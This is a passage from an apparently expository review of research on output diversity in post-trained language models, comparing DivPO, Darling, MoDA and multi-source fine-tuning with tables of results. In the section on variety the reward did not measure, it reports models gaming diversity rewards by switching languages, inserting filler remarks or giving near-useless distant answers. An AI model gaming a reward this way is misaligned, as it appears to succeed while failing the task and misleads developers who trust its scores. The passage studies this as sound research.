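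A request without the template differs from anything in the model's fine-tuning data, so some of the added variety may come from the model handling the unfamiliar format poorly. Yun and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B once with the template and once without it. Neither run used a judge. The table shows embedding distances for four of their tasks.

| Fine-tuning | Requests | Explanations | Factual questions | Long story prompts | Short stories |
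|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With template | With template | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| With template | Bare | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Without template | Bare | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

On explanations, factual questions and long story prompts, the model fine-tuned and prompted without a template gave clearly more varied answers than the one fine-tuned and prompted with it. On short stories the difference was only 0.03, so most of the gain there from prompting without the template depended on the mismatch with fine-tuning. The mismatch also lowered accuracy on school mathematics, where the model fine-tuned with the template solved 39 percent of problems when prompted with it and 24 percent when prompted without it. The model fine-tuned without a template solved 44 percent, so its extra variety did not reduce its accuracy.

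The format therefore affects diversity, but Yun and colleagues give no diversity figures for a base model, so their results can't show how much of the loss from post-training it explains. The random-choice study is a better test, because Jang and colleagues also ran base and post-trained models with identical prompts that contained three worked examples and no chat template. With these prompts, the total variation distance for Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.46 in the post-trained version, compared with 0.54 when the post-trained version used its template. About three quarters of the increase thus remained without the template, and in OLMo-2 after SFT, nearly all of the increase did.

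The worked examples were pairs of questions and answers, which might act as a weak chat format. But the researchers then held the prompt fixed and added the parameter changes from post-training to the base model in steps of 25 percent. The distance in Qwen rose with every step, from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.52 with 125 percent of it. The format alone can't explain this rise, because only the parameters changed. At least for random choice, the template makes an existing concentration worse.

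The chat template could also help narrowing spread. Its markers appear in every request, so cooking answers and love poems partly depend on the same input, which may increase the inner product of their gradients. If so, training on judged cooking answers would reduce the diversity of poems more when both requests use the template. Researchers could check this by sampling from domains the judge never scored, with and without the template.

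## Changing only the rule that picks the training pairs

A chat template narrows output whatever the judge prefers, and most comparisons of trained models change several such factors at once. A better test of the judge's effect keeps the candidate answers, their scores and the training method the same, and changes only the rule that uses the scores to pick training pairs. If the usual rule causes the narrowing, another rule should reduce it. Wang and colleagues changed the rule by taking rejected responses from the initial model, but they did not measure diversity. Falahati and colleagues alternated two rewards, but their test on text measured only diversity of wording.

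### Unusual good answers against common poor ones

Ordinary DPO usually pairs the candidate with the highest score and the candidate with the lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, replaced this rule with one they call DivPO:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers whose scores lie within $\rho$ percent of the top of the pool's score range form the chosen set. Those within $\rho$ percent of the bottom form the rejected set.
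3. The most unusual answer in the chosen set becomes the chosen response.
4. The most common answer in the rejected set becomes the rejected response.

Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss. With $\rho=0$ the rule is the same as DPO's, and with $\rho=50$ every answer belongs to one of the sets. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that its words are rare in the pool, or that a prompted language model singles it out.

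Suppose a model suggests family outings, and its six possible answers have these scores and probabilities.

| Answer | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Picnic in the park | 9.0 | 40% |
| Museum | 8.5 | 15% |
| Evening walk to watch bats | 7.5 | 5% |
| Cinema | 5.0 | 10% |
| Shopping centre | 2.5 | 25% |
| Counting lampposts | 1.0 | 5% |

DPO uses the picnic as the chosen response and the lampposts as the rejected one. With $\rho=25$, the chosen set contains responses scoring at least 7 and the rejected set contains those scoring at most 3, so DivPO uses the bat walk as the chosen response and the shopping centre as the rejected one. If training doubles the weight of the chosen response, halves that of the rejected one and rescales the weights, the average score rises from 6.4 to 7.3 under DPO and to 7.0 under DivPO. The chance that two suggestions differ falls from 74 to 61 percent under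 DPO but stays at 74 percent under DivPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to list five words for a story with a given title. It wrote 100 lists for each of 5,000 training titles, and ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scored them. The table shows the results for new titles when "unusual" meant improbable. Sixteen lists of five words can contain at most 80 different words.

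| Picking rule | Different words in 16 lists | Average score | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.1178 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, $\rho=1$ | 26.2 | 0.1752 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, $\rho=10$ | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, $\rho=20$ | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, $\rho=30$ | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, $\rho=40$ | 64.6 | 0.1579 | 53.7% |
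| DivPO, $\rho=50$ | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 39.7% |

The study's abstract claims a 74.6 percent increase in story diversity at similar win rates. That increase, from 31.1 to 54.3 words, comes with a drop in win rate from 83.5 to 67.7 percent. At a win rate similar to DPO's, the gain is about 10 percent. The gain is also smaller in complete stories. When the untrained Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list, the 16 stories for a title contained 15 percent more distinct words with DivPO's lists at $\rho=30$ than with DPO's.

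The steady rise down the table is the best evidence that the selection rule affects diversity. Every DivPO row uses the same candidates, scores and loss, but the number of different words nearly triples as $\rho$ grows. The trend was the same with the other two definitions of "unusual". At $\rho=1$, the rule is almost the same as DPO's and should give about the same diversity, yet the model used five fewer different words than the DPO model. Differences of that size may therefore come from chance or from details of training.

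A larger $\rho$ also weakens selection for quality, which might preserve variety by itself. But at $\rho=30$ and above, the lists are more varied than the starting model's. Weaker selection alone can't explain that, so the rule must be pushing the model towards rare answers. Lanchantin and colleagues did not include a control that picked at random within the two sets, which would separate the two effects.

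### Fresh candidates at every step

The closest Lanchantin and colleagues came to training in separate rounds was online training, in which the current model writes new candidates at every step. The model had to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation, in a fixed data format. An automatic checker scored correctly formatted answers 1 and all others 0. In DPO, the preferred answer in each pair was correctly formatted and the rejected one was not, whereas most DivPO pairs compared a rare answer with a common one, both correctly formatted.

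Diversity is the share of different values among correctly formatted answers, averaged over the three attributes. DPO scored 20.4 percent offline, where all candidates came from the starting model, and 8.5 percent online. DivPO, with rare words as its criterion, scored 45.0 percent offline and 54.1 percent online. Longer training may account for some of DPO's drop, since the online model trained for 400 steps and the offline one for 50. But DivPO also trained for longer online, 350 steps against 100, and its diversity rose.

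The starting model scored 24.1 percent, but that isn't a fair baseline because it formatted fewer than half of its 10,000 answers correctly, and a smaller pool contains fewer repeats. It produced about 1,100 different values per attribute, compared with 2,000 for offline DPO. Online DPO produced only about 850 from more than twice as many correct answers as the starting model, so it did lose diversity. The checker did not rank any of those answers above the others, so this loss resembles the drift towards one of several equally good actions that Dang and colleagues analysed. DivPO removed the loss without lowering quality, since both online models scored about 0.14 on ArmoRM.

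### Rewarding answers with a different meaning

An answer can use rare words without expressing a new idea, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, rewarded differences in meaning. Their method, Darling, sorts a model's eight answers to a prompt into groups by meaning, using a classifier trained on human judgments of whether two answers are equivalent. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by this share. The training algorithm, a version of GRPO, then favours answers with above-average rewards.

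Suppose three of four answers make the same joke and score 0.9 each, while the fourth makes a different joke and scores 0.6. Training on quality alone favours the repeated joke, because its score is above the average of 0.825. Multiplying each score by the answer's diversity share, which is 1/3 for the repeated joke and 1 for the other, gives 0.3 and 0.6, so training favours the different joke. Unlike DivPO, the method has no quality threshold, so a sufficiently unusual answer can beat a better one.

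Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using a reward model to score quality. The two diversity measures in the table come from NoveltyBench, a separate set of prompts. The last column gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Different meanings per prompt | Distinct 4-grams | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
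| GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| GRPO, unscaled | 2.28 | 94.1% | 52.6% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 94.1% | 43.5% |
| Quality × unusual 4-grams, unscaled | 3.59 | 95.6% | 53.8% |
| Quality × different meaning, scaled | 3.35 | 94.9% | 51.6% |
| Darling (quality × different meaning, unscaled) | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

Ordinary GRPO cut the number of meanings by more than half, while the 4-gram score hardly changed. Darling restored the number of meanings and improved quality. But GRPO normally divides each group's rewards by their spread, which magnifies tiny differences between near-equal answers. Darling also omits this scaling, so the fairer comparison is with unscaled GRPO, which produced 2.28 meanings to Darling's 5.49.

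In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GRPO reduced the number of meanings from 2.95 to 2.31, and Darling raised it to 4.26.

Gains also appeared beyond the training prompts. On a creative-writing benchmark that the training did not target, the 8-billion-parameter model was rated 905 with Darling and 659 with GRPO, though that benchmark measures quality, not diversity. For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained separate models with an automatic checker and a new classifier for equivalent solutions. Across four competitions, Qwen3-4B's average pass@128 was 61.0 percent with Darling and 53.4 percent with GRPO, and its average pass@1 was 26.9 percent with Darling and 23.4 percent with GRPO. The competition problems were new, but these models had trained on mathematics, so the result doesn't show that the gain extends to other domains.

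### One model with six numbered roles

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), adds a role label to the prompt, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The model answers each training prompt once in every role. Each answer receives a quality reward, plus a diversity reward equal to half its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five roles' answers. It receives the diversity reward only if its quality exceeds a threshold based on five answers from the starting model. Users who want one ordinary answer leave out the role label.

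Qwen3-8B gave 18 different answers when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, and the version trained with MoDA gave 40. On open-ended requests held out from training, with reasoning switched off, the mean embedding distance was 0.132 for the starting model, 0.185 to 0.203 for two versions of Darling, 0.274 for DivPO and 0.482 for MoDA. DivPO scored higher than Darling here, but Li and colleagues found the opposite when they counted meanings. On a task that asked for new scientific papers based on earlier work, MoDA's distance was 0.176, slightly above the starting model's 0.155.

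The researchers also trained versions without some of the components. These runs made two passes over the data, while the main Qwen3-8B run made four, which probably explains why the full method's figure is lower here. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests, with role numbers in the prompt.

| Version | Embedding distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Role numbers without training | 0.145 | 56.6% |
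| Quality reward only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
| Both rewards, one role | 0.239 | 69.9% |
| Full method, six roles | 0.257 | 71.6% |
| Diversity reward only | 0.993 | 10.7% |

The version with a single role came close to the full method, so most of the gain came from the diversity reward. Training on quality alone lowered the distance from 0.145 to 0.131, a loss of about a tenth in an already narrow model. Adding the diversity reward raised it to 0.257, a gain many times larger than that loss. A rule that favours unusual answers can therefore increase diversity whatever narrowed the model, so its success does not identify the cause.

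The Llama experiment of Li and colleagues is stronger evidence, because GRPO did cause a large loss there, and changing only the reward prevented it. Whether training a model on its own answers narrows its output therefore depends on which answers the training favours. It is still unclear how much of the loss comes from the judge's particular preferences, since no run rewarded answers at random. All three studies scored quality with reward models or automatic checkers, so none tested a prompted language model as the judge of quality.

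### More writers instead of another rule

Developers can also vary the training text itself. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on answers to about 13,500 general prompts, with no judge choosing the answers. A single Llama model wrote all the answers in one version of the data, four models wrote a quarter each in another, and people wrote them in a third. The table gives lexical diversity across 100 answers to different prompts, calculated as 100 minus self-BLEU in percent.

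| Source of the training answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| One small model | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| Four small models | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| One medium model | – | 55.1 |
| Four medium models | – | 58.9 |
| One large model | – | 57.2 |
| Four large models | – | 61.7 |
| People | 52.1 | 61.5 |

Fine-tuning on more writers improved the larger model by 1 to 4 points but did not help the smaller one. Embedding distances showed no significant differences. Schaffelder and Gatt rely mainly on perplexity, which under the original 8-billion-parameter Llama was higher for answers produced after fine-tuning on four writers (1.38) than on one (1.26). But text in the style of other models would be harder for Llama to predict even if it were all alike.

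Karouzos and colleagues suspected that Olmo 3's Instruct line stayed more varied than its Think line because it had more teachers. This experiment gives that idea little support, although it compared answers to different prompts, while theirs compared answers to the same prompt.

### Variety that the reward did not measure

Models trained on a diversity score can game it, as the question-writing model in *R-Diverse* did. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual 4-grams in mathematics, the model switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell slightly below GRPO's. When MoDA's diversity reward was used alone, the embedding distance between answers came close to that between unrelated texts, and the answers were nearly useless.

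The quality threshold prevents the worst of this, but perhaps not all of it. With reasoning switched on, MoDA's answers to the same request were 0.909 apart, compared with the 0.89 that Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers to unrelated requests, though the encoders may differ. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives no quality score for these answers, only the model's accuracy on standard tests. On NoveltyBench, which scores the answers themselves, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 as the distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800.

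An evaluation can miss the same problems that the reward misses. Darling's classifier learned from the same human labels as the classifier NoveltyBench uses to count distinct meanings, so a high count partly shows that training achieved what it rewarded. The rise in pass@128 is better evidence of useful variety, because pass@128 depends only on whether answers are correct.

Published examples show similarities that these scores would miss. When asked to name a single shop that sells leather wallets, without explanation, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" four times. After Darling training, it named three different shops in four answers, but every answer went on to give a long explanation anyway, and three praised the shop's photographs. The starting model for MoDA recommended *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. MoDA's six roles recommended six different well-known books, but four had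 similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

DivPO's preference for improbable answers could also create a shared style. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DivPO-trained model's lists included "perspicacious", "maelstrom" and "ennui". We would need to compare answers across titles to see whether the model chose such ornate words for every title, but the main diversity results for all three methods compare only answers to the same prompt.
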